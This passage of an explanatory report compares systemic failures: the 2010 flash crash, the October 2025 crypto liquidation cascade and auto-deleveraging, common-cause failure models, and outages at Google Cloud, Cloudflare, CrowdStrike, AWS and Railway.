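Menkveld and Yueshen place more weight on the fragmentation of trading across many markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep the price of the E-mini in line with that of a popular fund that tracks the same index. If that link broke during the crash, E-mini sellers would have had to rely on E-mini buyers alone, which could be extremely costly. They describe their evidence as "suggestive". Fragmentation also fits the wild prices in individual shares and funds, which traded on many exchanges. But the E-mini trades on only one exchange, and it had fallen steeply before most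 of those prices appeared. US share trading was also fragmented on every other day that spring, so fragmentation alone does not explain why the crash happened when it did.

The most publicised suspect was Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near London's Heathrow airport. In 2015, US prosecutors charged him with 22 offences, including spoofing, which means placing orders to move a price without intending to trade on them. *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (Peterson, 2015) reports that the authorities put his profits at $40 million. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

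His guilty plea established that he had spoofed the market, not that he had caused the crash. Large false sell orders could have discouraged buyers and thinned the market that day. But by the authorities' own account, he switched off his main spoofing program at about 2.40, before the steepest part of the fall, and they accused him of spoofing on many other days without a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the orders millisecond by millisecond and thought it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing caused the crash. Like the joint report, they blamed the large sale combined with the state of the market.

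The evidence best supports that combination, and the model of the loop helps explain why the rival accounts overlap so much. The fund's sale caused much of the first fall, D. Scarce buyers, fast reselling and broken links between markets all raised g, and spoofing may have done so too. A $4.1 billion sale could therefore pass almost unnoticed on one day and start a crash on another. The records do not show how much each factor contributed, because the factors all operated during the same few minutes.

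### Margin, forced sales and automatic deleveraging

In cryptocurrency futures, the exchange itself does much of the automatic selling, whereas the selling programs of 2010 belonged to many different traders. The main product is the perpetual future, a contract that follows the price of a currency such as Bitcoin and never expires. A trader deposits only a fraction of the contract's value, and this deposit is called margin.

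*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who controls $10,000 of a currency with $1,000 of margin. A 1% move in the price gains or loses the trader 10% of that margin, so a fall of about 10% uses up all of it. The exchange therefore sells the position before the price falls that far, whether or not the trader agrees. This forced sale, called a liquidation, lowers the price, which can bring the next trader's margin below the minimum.

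If the price is falling fast, the exchange may be unable to sell in time. If it can only sell after a 12% fall, the trader has lost $1,200 but put up only $1,000, so $200 is missing. Another trader, who made an equally large bet that the price would fall, is owed $1,200. The exchange can make up the difference from a reserve. Once the reserve runs short, the exchange uses automatic deleveraging, which closes profitable positions early to cover other traders' losses. It might close the second trader's position at the price where the first trader's money ran out, so the second trader would receive $1,000 instead of $1,200.

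Exchanges do this because they often cannot recover a debt later. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that there may be no practical way to pursue traders who keep their money in their own digital wallets, so a rule has to settle the loss immediately.

### 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency prices dropped on the evening of 10 October 2025 (all times are UTC) after President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on imports from China. Tallies published at the time put liquidations across all exchanges at more than $19 billion in a day, the largest total on record. This figure is the size of the positions that exchanges closed. Traders lost much less, because most had put up only a fraction of their position's value as margin. The true total is uncertain. Binance, the largest exchange, has stopped publishing detailed liquidation records, according to Garcia Seuma's earlier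 study, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

The best evidence comes from Hyperliquid, a smaller exchange that makes every position and forced sale public. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) puts its liquidations at $2.1 billion in 12 minutes, which left $304.5 million of losses that the traders' margin could not cover. To fill the gap, Hyperliquid took $704.6 million from profitable traders, more than twice the shortfall. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of positions closed by automatic deleveraging that day, most of them between 21.16 and 21.21.

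How much automatic deleveraging hurt a profitable trader depended on why they held the position. Someone who had simply bet on a fall may have benefited from having the bet closed near the bottom, since prices then rebounded. But many traders bet on a fall to protect currency they own. They lost that protection while prices were still swinging, which left them exposed to any further fall.

One advantage of automatic deleveraging and similar backstops is that they weaken the loop, because a position that the exchange settles privately does not push down the market price. In the worst minute, 21.19, Hyperliquid liquidated $641 million of positions but sold only about $64 million of them on the open market. Its backstop took the rest, and took 63% over the whole crash. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a backstop have a higher g and suggests Binance as a contrasting case, but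 that contrast is doubtful because Binance also uses automatic deleveraging.

### How strong the crypto loop was

Garcia Seuma used Hyperliquid's records to estimate g, and the estimates are surprisingly low. They are about 0.03 for the day before the crash, 0.10 for the last three hours before it and 0.20 for its worst half hour. At 0.20, an initial fall of 1% grows to only 1.25%. A second estimate comes from comparing the $644 million of forced sales on the open market in the first half hour with the total of $733 million over nearly 16 hours. If the earlier sales caused all the later ones, g was about 0.12.

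These figures probably understate the strength of the loop. The second method treats everything in the first half hour as the original shock, although some of those sales must have triggered others. The first method depends on how far each dollar of forced selling moved the price, which it estimates at only a third of the previous day's level. Yet the quoted cost of trading quickly rose to between three and nine times its usual level during the crashes that Garcia Seuma studied on Hyperliquid. If each dollar had moved the price as much as it had the day before, g would have been about 0.6 in the worst half hour.

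The estimates also cover only one exchange. By the same figures, about a fifth of the roughly 11% fall in that half hour came from forced sales on Hyperliquid's open market. The rest came from outside that loop, including from traders who sold by choice and forced sales on other exchanges. Traders quickly carry a price change from one exchange to the others, so the loop across the whole market could have been much stronger. Garcia Seuma acknowledges this and leaves measuring the wider loop to later work.

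Even a good estimate of g might not provide much warning. If the simple model were accurate, price falls that began with a higher g should have grown more. Garcia Seuma tested this on 157 falls in Bitcoin's price and found no such relationship, although in simulations the test detected one about 96% of the time. One reason is that the two parts of g tended to offset each other, since each dollar of selling usually moved the price less when many positions were close to liquidation. The model helps explain how a loop amplifies a fall, but g has to be measured as the crash unfolds, and by then most of the damage may be done. On Hyperliquid, 88% of the forced selling on the open market happened in the first 30 minutes.

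### The dispute over Binance's price feeds

An exchange must price what a trader has deposited to decide whether the trader has enough margin. Binance accepted several tokens that were supposed to keep a steady value, including USDe, which its issuer designed to stay close to one dollar. Binance valued these tokens using prices from its own market. During the crash, USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar on some other markets. Traders who had deposited it appeared to have much less margin, and Binance liquidated some of them. It later paid $283 million in compensation.

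Critics argued that this pricing fault caused the crash or made it far worse. Binance replied that the market reached its low at about 21.20 and the tokens lost their value only after 21.36. Garcia Seuma's two studies reflect both views. The first calls the event a "collateral-depeg cascade", in which deposited tokens lost their fixed value, and the second groups it with sudden shocks from tariff news.

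Hyperliquid's records support Binance's account of the order of events, since the worst minute on Hyperliquid was 21.19 and most of the forced selling was over by 21.20. The records do not rule out smaller, earlier errors in Binance's prices, which might have triggered liquidations that only Binance could see. On the available evidence, the faulty prices probably added to some customers' losses but did not start the crash. The compensation is consistent with this, because Binance owed its customers accurate prices whatever caused the crash.

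### Recovery, reversal and who bore the loss

| | 6 May 2010 | 10 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Most prices back to normal about 23 minutes after the E-mini's low | Partial rebound within a day, but Bitcoin still below its earlier price at the end of the year |
| Reversal | Exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades | Forced closures stood, though Binance paid $283 million |
| Main losers | People who sold near the low, including the fund | Traders with borrowed exposure, and some profitable traders |

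Recovery times differed partly because the two falls had different triggers. No news on the afternoon of 6 May gave investors a reason to value US companies so much lower, so buyers had good reason to return. The tariff threat was real news, and Bitcoin's later decline had other causes too. Still, crypto prices often rebound quickly. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) identified 66 occasions between June 2020 and December 2024 when Bitcoin futures fell by more than 3% within five minutes. The price soon regained at least half of the loss in 43 of them.

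A price rebound helps only those who still hold the asset. An investor who had bought shares without borrowing and did not sell on 6 May 2010 had recovered most of the loss by the end of the afternoon. A trader whose margin could cover only a 10% fall lost all of it once the price had dropped that far, and gained nothing when the price rose again.

In 2010, the exchanges could agree on which trades to cancel because they were few and had the same regulator. But they used a blunt threshold, so an investor whose stop-loss order sold at 65% below the earlier price got the shares back, while one whose order sold at 55% below had to accept the loss. The crypto exchanges had no common procedure for cancelling trades. Binance compensated customers harmed by its token prices but did not restore positions lost in the general fall.

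## Scale: one faulty change that reaches a whole network

In the market crashes of 2010 and 2025, selling spread from one program to the next through the price. A large computer network is more exposed to common-cause failures, because a central system sends the same instructions to every machine and one mistake can disable the whole network. Three recent outages began with a faulty change of this kind, one at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage, and two at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks.

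### Code and configuration

Engineers change a large online service by releasing new code or by changing its configuration, the settings and data that the code reads while it runs. Companies usually release code gradually, one region or group of machines at a time, so that a fault appears while most machines still run the old version. But they often send configuration changes to every machine within seconds or minutes.

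Companies have good reasons to release data and settings faster than new code. Cloudflare scores how likely each website visit is to come from a bot, and it updates the data behind the scores every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods. Google Cloud manages each customer's usage limits worldwide, so it copies every change to all its regions almost instantly. But a setting can do as much damage as new code. Knight Capital's obsolete function did nothing for about nine years until a flag on an order activated it.

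### Why extra copies do not protect against a shared fault

Suppose a service runs at ten sites, each of which is down 1% of the time, and any one of them could carry the whole load. If the sites fail independently, the probability that all ten are down at once is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. A service that reliable would have been down for less than a hundredth of a second since the universe began. Now suppose a shared fault, such as a bad setting, disables all ten sites 0.1% of the time. The probability that all ten are down rises to about 10⁻³, or nearly nine hours a year. Adding an eleventh site would make it a hundred times less likely that every site fails independently at once, but it would not reduce the downtime from the shared fault.

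Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because reactors depend on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. Their best-known method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain, it divides the failure rate of a part, λ, into an independent rate and a common-cause rate:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(common)

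β = λ(common) ÷ λ

β is therefore the share of a part's failures that have a common cause. If each of n identical sites is down with probability p, a simplified version of the model gives:

probability that all n are down ≈ [(1 − β) × p]ⁿ + β × p

In the example, p is 1% and the shared fault accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that, so β is 10%. The table shows how the probability that every site is down changes with β and the number of sites.

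| Sites | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 999 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When β is 10%, the second site makes complete failure about nine times less likely. The third cuts the remaining risk by only about 7%, and the other seven add almost nothing.

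The value of β is hard to determine. An international safety standard, IEC 61508, uses values between 0.5% and 5% for the part of a safety system that makes decisions, and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and the devices that carry out its commands. Analysts choose a value by answering 37 questions about matters such as physical separation and staff training. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary. The model also assumes that a common cause disables every copy, which is often too pessimistic.

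The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now uses a more detailed version, the alpha-factor method, which estimates separately how often two, three or more parts fail together. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* derives these figures from 15 years of equipment failures. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* says operating experience shows that common causes contribute significantly to the time that safety systems are unavailable. When one part fails, plant operators often test its backup and argue that a successful test proves the fault was independent. The NRC disagrees, because poor maintenance or a bad design could still have affected both parts.

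Rausand and Lundteigen list shared software among the features that expose several parts to one cause. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapt the beta factor model to software in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* and stress the need to consider software-specific attributes. When every copy of a program executes the same bad instruction, β (the share of failures that affect all copies at once) is close to 100%, even if it is low for hardware faults such as broken disks and worn-out fans.

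Physical backups can have a shared weakness too. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, cite the 2021 fire at a data centre owned by the French provider OVHcloud, where some customers had their backups in the building that burned down.

In a failure at a Google data centre in Britain, a standby controller failed in the same way as the active one. The two controllers were meant to start the site's diesel generators if both main power lines failed, while batteries supplied power for about five minutes. On 20 October 2026, engineers had disconnected one line for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other. Google Cloud (2026) reports that both controllers ran the same logic and used the same sensors, which measured the voltage on the disconnected line at a point before the open switch. That point still had voltage, so neither controller started the generators.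 The batteries ran out, and customers had problems for just over six hours.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of its November outage on the day it happened. At 11.05 (all times are UTC), engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see the details of more tables. Another program regularly searched this database to build the data file for bot scores. Its search specified a table but not which of two internal databases to look in. Until then only one of them had been visible, so the omission had made no difference. After the change, the search returned duplicate entries, which went into the file.

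The file lists "features", the traits of a web request that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether the request came from a bot. To save time, the software that handles Cloudflare's traffic reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. Cloudflare was using about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but it must have more than tripled to pass 200 features, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference in its account. The software could have been written to reject the file and keep using the previous one. Instead it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

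Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, which would normally limit the damage. But the program rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent each new version to the entire network. Every machine received a bad file if the search ran on a part of the database that already had the change, and a good one otherwise. The whole network therefore kept failing and recovering until the change had reached the entire database.

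This pattern misled the engineers into suspecting an attack, because internal errors rarely come and go like that. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence, so some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both the network and the page.

The first errors reached customers at 11.28 according to the account's timeline, or 11.20 according to its introduction. An automated test detected the problem at 11.31. Engineers first concentrated on slow responses from a storage service, which turned out to be a symptom. At 13.05 they let that service and the login system bypass the current version of the failing software, which reduced the harm. By 13.37 they were confident that the bot file was the trigger. They stopped sending new versions of the file at 14.24 and had distributed an old one worldwide by 14.30.

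Cloudflare detected the fault in about three minutes, took about two hours to diagnose it and spent most of another hour repairing it. Once engineers had tested the old file, it reached the whole network in about six minutes through the same distribution system that had spread the fault. Some services took until 17.06 to recover, partly because they needed restarting and partly because a backlog of login attempts overloaded Cloudflare's control panel.

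Cloudflare called this outage its worst since 2019 and the only one since then to stop most of its core traffic. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software that day because it was moving customers from the old one to the new one. Both read the faulty file. The new version returned errors, while the old one gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real people. Customers on the old version who did not use the scores noticed nothing. Running two versions spared some customers, but far fewer than it would have if each version had used its own data.

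### Google Cloud in June 2025 and Cloudflare in February 2026

Google had released the code behind its June outage gradually, but this did not reveal the fault. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full incident report. The program at fault checks that each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025, Google began adding a new kind of quota check to it, region by region. The new code could not handle missing data, but it ran only when a particular kind of policy existed. No such policy existed yet, so the release reached every region without the faulty lines running. Knight's staged installation had missed its fault for much the same reason.

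On 12 June, at about 10.45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy record with blank fields entered the database. Google's system copied it to every region within seconds. In each region the checking program read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again, and Google Cloud began to reject customers' requests around the world.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built in a switch to turn off the new check, and they finished using it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In the largest ones, the common-cause failure set off a cascade when so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. One region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's first summary, reposted in thenote.app's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), puts the whole disruption at three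 hours. The outage also disabled the page where Google reports outages, so its first public notice came about an hour late.

Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 affected customers who bring their own internet addresses to its network. Cloudflare announces blocks of these addresses, called prefixes, to other networks so that they can route traffic to them. If it withdraws a prefix, traffic has no route to the customer. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces the fault to a new automated task for removing prefixes that customers no longer wanted. The task was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it sent the search term for them without a value. The receiving program treated this as a request for all prefixes, and the task began deleting everything on the resulting list.

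Cloudflare had tested the steps that a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customers' data by itself. The task started at 17.56 and worked through the list until an engineer shut it down at 18.46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes, or roughly 22 a minute. Many customers could restore their own routes from the control panel, but this didn't work for about 300 prefixes whose service settings had also disappeared. Engineers had to send those settings back to every machine on the network, and finished at 23.03. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline adds up to an hour less.

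| | Google Cloud, June 2025 | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Cloudflare, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Policy record with blank fields | Database change that enlarged a data file | Deletion task with an empty search term |
| Speed of spread | Worldwide within seconds | To all machines, with a new file every five minutes | About 22 prefixes a minute |
| Reach | Every region | The whole network and most core traffic | About 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes |
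| Time until engineers stopped the fault | 40 minutes | About 3 hours | 50 minutes |
| Total duration | About 3 hours | 5 hours 38 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |

A faster halt would have helped differently in June and February. In June, n in the loss formula reached its maximum within seconds, so stopping sooner could have shortened the outage but not spared any region. In February, n grew steadily. Stopping the task after ten minutes would have limited the damage to about 220 prefixes, while letting it run would have removed every prefix in a little over three hours.

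### Whether a few large providers raise total risk

In *The state as tenant*, Commuri (2026) reports that three companies control 63% of the world's cloud capacity and argues that this exposes governments to a new kind of systemic risk. Large providers may fail less often than the many small systems they replace, but each failure can affect more users at once.

Suppose a thousand companies run their own computer systems, and each system is down one day in a hundred, independently of the rest. On a typical day about ten companies are down, and there are almost never more than 30 down at once. Then they all move to a single provider that is down one day in a thousand. The average number of companies down falls from ten to one, but when the provider is down, all thousand companies are down.

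If harm is proportional to the number of companies down, the move cuts average harm to a tenth. But if companies normally cover for each other, as when shoppers go to another store or banks route payments through a rival, harm might grow with the square of the number down. The average of that square is about 110 with separate systems and 1,000 with the shared provider, so the move would make average harm about nine times as high.

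A column on VoxEU, an economics site, says that outsourcing to the cloud "lowers volatility and fattens the tails" in finance. It adds that banks lose the variety that stops one fault from disabling them all, along with the in-house experts who could improvise in a crisis. The column says an outage alone would probably not cause a financial crisis, because the financial system has many ways to recover. An outage during a panic like that of autumn 2008 would be more dangerous, but that combination is rare.

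*Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (Asensio, Bouveret and Harris, 2021), a study for the European Union's securities regulator, is the most explicit attempt to measure the effect. It models 20 firms that settle trades through a clearing house. With in-house systems, a firm has a 0.18% chance each hour of a new outage and a 78% chance each hour of repairing an existing one. With a cloud provider, those chances fall to 0.056% and 24%, so outages are rarer but last about 4.2 hours on average instead of 1.3. On these figures, a firm is down about 0.23% of the time either way.

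Asensio and colleagues counted an event as systemic if at least three firms were down together for two hours. They found such events about a thousand times more likely when firms used the cloud. Where only outages of eight hours or more matter, repairing faults faster helps more than having fewer of them. In one version of the model, doubling the repair rate met the safety target, but halving the number of outages did not. All three outages at Google and Cloudflare lasted more than two hours for some customers, but none lasted eight.

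The thousandfold figure is probably much too high. It comes from a model in which firms running their own systems fail independently, and Asensio and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption overstates the effect of the cloud. Such firms can fail together, as they did when the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed computers that companies ran themselves. The model also treats every provider outage as disabling all of the provider's clients, although many outages are local. Its cloud data come from one provider's reports and leave out observations with no outages.

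Scott, Gulliver and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cloud Adoption in the Financial Sector and Concentration Risk* that traditional systems might not avoid concentration either, and that large providers have better security and can spread a customer's work across many data centres. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, sponsors their institute, but the argument about data centres is sound for physical faults. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) includes a cooling failure in Virginia and drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf. A customer with copies in other regions has some protection against both, but those copies would not have helped against Google's blank policy record.

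Evidence from actual losses is thin. Asensio and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Aldasoro and others, which found that cyber incidents cost less where companies invest more in the cloud. The study's data contained only small losses, so it supports the claim about average losses but cannot test the claim about extreme ones. Lopez and Nkameni note that few catastrophes have affected large numbers of insured companies at once so far, and give the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks as examples. The case that concentration makes the worst outages larger therefore rests mainly on how the systems work and on outages that lasted hours. This case is strong for the number of customers affected but weaker for the cost.

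A second provider can remove much of the added risk. In the model by Asensio and colleagues, systemic events became about as rare as with in-house systems once every firm could switch instantly to a backup from another provider. This works only if the two providers share few weaknesses, and it costs money. A firm that pays for a backup also protects its trading partners, who pay nothing, so firms may buy less protection than the system needs. Asensio and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to require backups.

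## Asymmetric control: actions that are easy to start and hard to stop or undo

In the Google and Cloudflare outages, the company that made the mistake could also correct it for everyone. Recovery takes much longer when a company can no longer reach the damaged machines, or when its repair tools depend on the service that has failed. It can also take longer when an outside company can shut down a service and the people who rely on it have no say.

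### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes of damage and days of repair

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and loads early each time the computer starts, to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do. If an ordinary program tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, Windows can close that program and keep running, but if kernel software does so, the whole computer usually stops.

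Falcon receives two kinds of update: program code and data files that describe suspicious behaviour. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new code goes to CrowdStrike's own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The data files did not go out in stages, and customers had little control over when they arrived. A customer who ran an older version of the code as a precaution still received the newest data.

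CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a detection feature that the company released in February 2024. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that ran it supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no failures at first because every test and early data file had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon did not need to read the field. CrowdStrike released four sets of rules for the feature in March and April without trouble.

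On 19 July it released two more, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A checking program approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, which took it past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. Like Knight's old trading function and Google's quota check, the faulty code had done no harm until a later change brought it into use.

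CrowdStrike released the file at 04.09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05.27. Computers that connected after that were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers include many companies that run critical services.

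Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, because Falcon loaded early in each restart, read the faulty file again and crashed Windows again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine in the hope that it would download the good file before crashing, preferably over a wired connection, which starts sooner than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start the machine another way and delete the file by hand, which could also require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. The day after the crash, Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick, SecurityWeek reported, but someone still had to take the stick to each computer.

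At 15 minutes per machine, technicians would have needed over two million hours to repair all 8.5 million machines, or about 1,200 years of full-time work for one person. The real total was lower because some computers recovered after a restart and CrowdStrike introduced automated techniques on 22 July. By the evening of 24 July, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was back to 97% of its usual level, and by 29 July it was about 99%. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service must have been lower. Reaching 97% took nearly six days, over a hundred times as long as the faulty file was available.

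### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

The most widely quoted estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage comes from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) puts the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix concluded that the outage had disrupted 124 of these 499 companies, then applied its own financial model, which draws on past cloud outages and live monitoring of technology firms. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, the figure covers lost revenue and extra expenses. The average loss was $44 million per affected company, but Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives a range from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.

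The estimate leaves out smaller companies, foreign companies and knock-on losses at businesses that depended on the 124, so the full cost could be much higher. But Parametrix published it only five days after the outage and based it on a model rather than on companies' accounts. Parametrix also sells outage insurance, so it benefits when outages look expensive. Guidewire Cyence, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated an economic loss of $1 billion to $3 billion, less than Parametrix's figure for the Fortune 500 alone.

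Estimates of the insured loss agree more closely:

| Estimate by | Insured loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Cyber insurance |
| CyberCube | $372 million to $1.4 billion | Cyber insurance, leaving out CrowdStrike's own policies |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |

Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) gives the figures for Guidewire and for CyberCube, another company that models cyber risks. Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, concluded that the loss would not be material for most insurers. One reason it gives is that cyber policies typically pay only for interruptions that outlast a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. Parametrix adds that large companies tend to carry much of the risk themselves and buy policies with low limits.

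By Parametrix's figures, at least 80% of the loss was uninsured. CrowdStrike said it would give customers about $60 million in credits, roughly 1% of the estimated $5.4 billion loss. Most of the cost fell on companies that could not have refused the file and on their customers, such as airline passengers, many of whom had probably never heard of CrowdStrike.

### AWS: a recovery that depended on what had failed

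CrowdStrike's own systems worked throughout its accident, but in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, AWS needed the failed service for its own recovery. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage in detail, with all times in US Pacific time.

Many AWS customers and many of AWS's own services use DynamoDB, a database service. To connect to it, a program looks up its name in DNS, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the connection. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so AWS updates them automatically. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan of which machines each name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. They run independently in separate parts of the region so that updates continue if one fails.

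Late on 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other in Virginia:

1. A slow Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a fast Enactor applied one of them to every name.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main name and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check.
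4. The fast Enactor, having finished, deleted plans that were much older than its own. One of them was the plan that the slow Enactor had just put into use.

At 11.48 p.m., DynamoDB's main domain name in the region lost all its addresses, so new connections to the database failed. The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on which process acts first. AWS ran several Enactors to make the system more reliable, but having more than one made the race possible. This fits Perrow's complaint that safety measures add complexity, although a single Enactor would have left AWS more exposed to ordinary breakdowns.

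The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that none of the three Enactors could update, so people had to repair them. Engineers identified the problem by 12.38 a.m. By 1.15 their temporary fixes had repaired internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored the addresses at 2.25, two hours and 37 minutes after the fault began.

The disruption went on for almost 12 more hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, keeps track of its physical servers through "leases", which a management program renews by checking on each server every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while it was down, and EC2 could not start new virtual computers on a server without a lease. Virtual computers that had already started kept running.

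When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts expired before it could finish them, which created more attempts. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". In an invented example, a program can renew 100 leases a minute, and each attempt expires after five minutes. If 5,000 servers apply at once, the program renews the first 500 leases in time. After that it renews almost nothing, because it is working through attempts that have already expired while the servers that made them rejoin the queue. If engineers clear the queue and let in 100 servers a minute, the program can renew the other 4,500 leases in 45 minutes.

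AWS's engineers eventually did something similar, but they had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other measures first. At 4.14 they limited incoming work and began restarting the management program's machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5.28. By then there was a backlog of network settings for new virtual computers, which took until 10.36 to clear. Some new machines went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed automatic health checks. The health-check system then removed equipment from service, some of it healthy, until engineers turned off part of the system at 9.36. AWS says the event ended at 2.20 p.m., but it did not finish restoring some customers' data warehouses until 4.05 the next morning.

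More than 80% of the 14½-hour event therefore came after AWS had repaired the original fault. The later disruption was narrower, mainly affecting customers who needed new capacity or whose connections passed through the faulty health checks. Still, the time AWS took to repair the original fault was a poor guide to how long customers would have trouble.

Customers who had paid for copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use them, though the copies lagged behind the originals in Virginia. Customers could not open support cases until 2.40 a.m. The support site had moved to another region as designed, but it locked out legitimate users because a system that supplied account details sent it invalid data.

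### Railway: an outage that customers could not refuse

Railway runs software for more than three million users, including companies and individual developers, on its own machines, AWS and Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's account. Within about an hour, software on all three had become unreachable.

Most of what is publicly known comes from Railway's employees. In *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) state that Google incorrectly suspended the account in an automated action that covered many accounts. They date the suspension to 22.20 UTC, but it probably began at about 22.10, because their timeline has alarms at 22.10 and engineers identifying the suspension at 22.19. Railway filed an urgent request at 22.22, and Google restored access to the account at 22.29.

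The reversal was fast, but the outage lasted about eight hours. The suspension had stopped Railway's virtual computers and cut off its disks, and restoring the account did not bring them back. The disks, computers and network each had to be recovered separately. The last disks were ready at 23.54, the network returned at about 01.30, and customers could not open Railway's control panel until 02.55. Khanduri and De Arkland did not yet know whether Google was responsible for the delay in restoring the network.

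The outage spread beyond Google because the machines that directed visitors to customers' software got their routes from a program that Railway had chosen to host on Google Cloud. The machines kept temporary copies of the routes, which began to expire at 22.35, six minutes after Google had restored the account. Software on AWS and on Railway's own machines was still running, but visitors could no longer reach it. During recovery, a burst of retried requests triggered an automatic limit that Railway also had no direct control over. GitHub, the code-hosting service, imposed the limit, which blocked some logins and software builds.

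InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported in May that Google had issued no public statement explaining the suspension. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* reports that Google had seen a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had already warned affected users that they might be locked out. Railway says that customers had no warning. Both claims could be true if Google warned the accounts it suspected most and then suspended a wider group, but neither company has published the messages that would show whether Railway was warned. Google's quick reversal suggests that it recognised a mistake.

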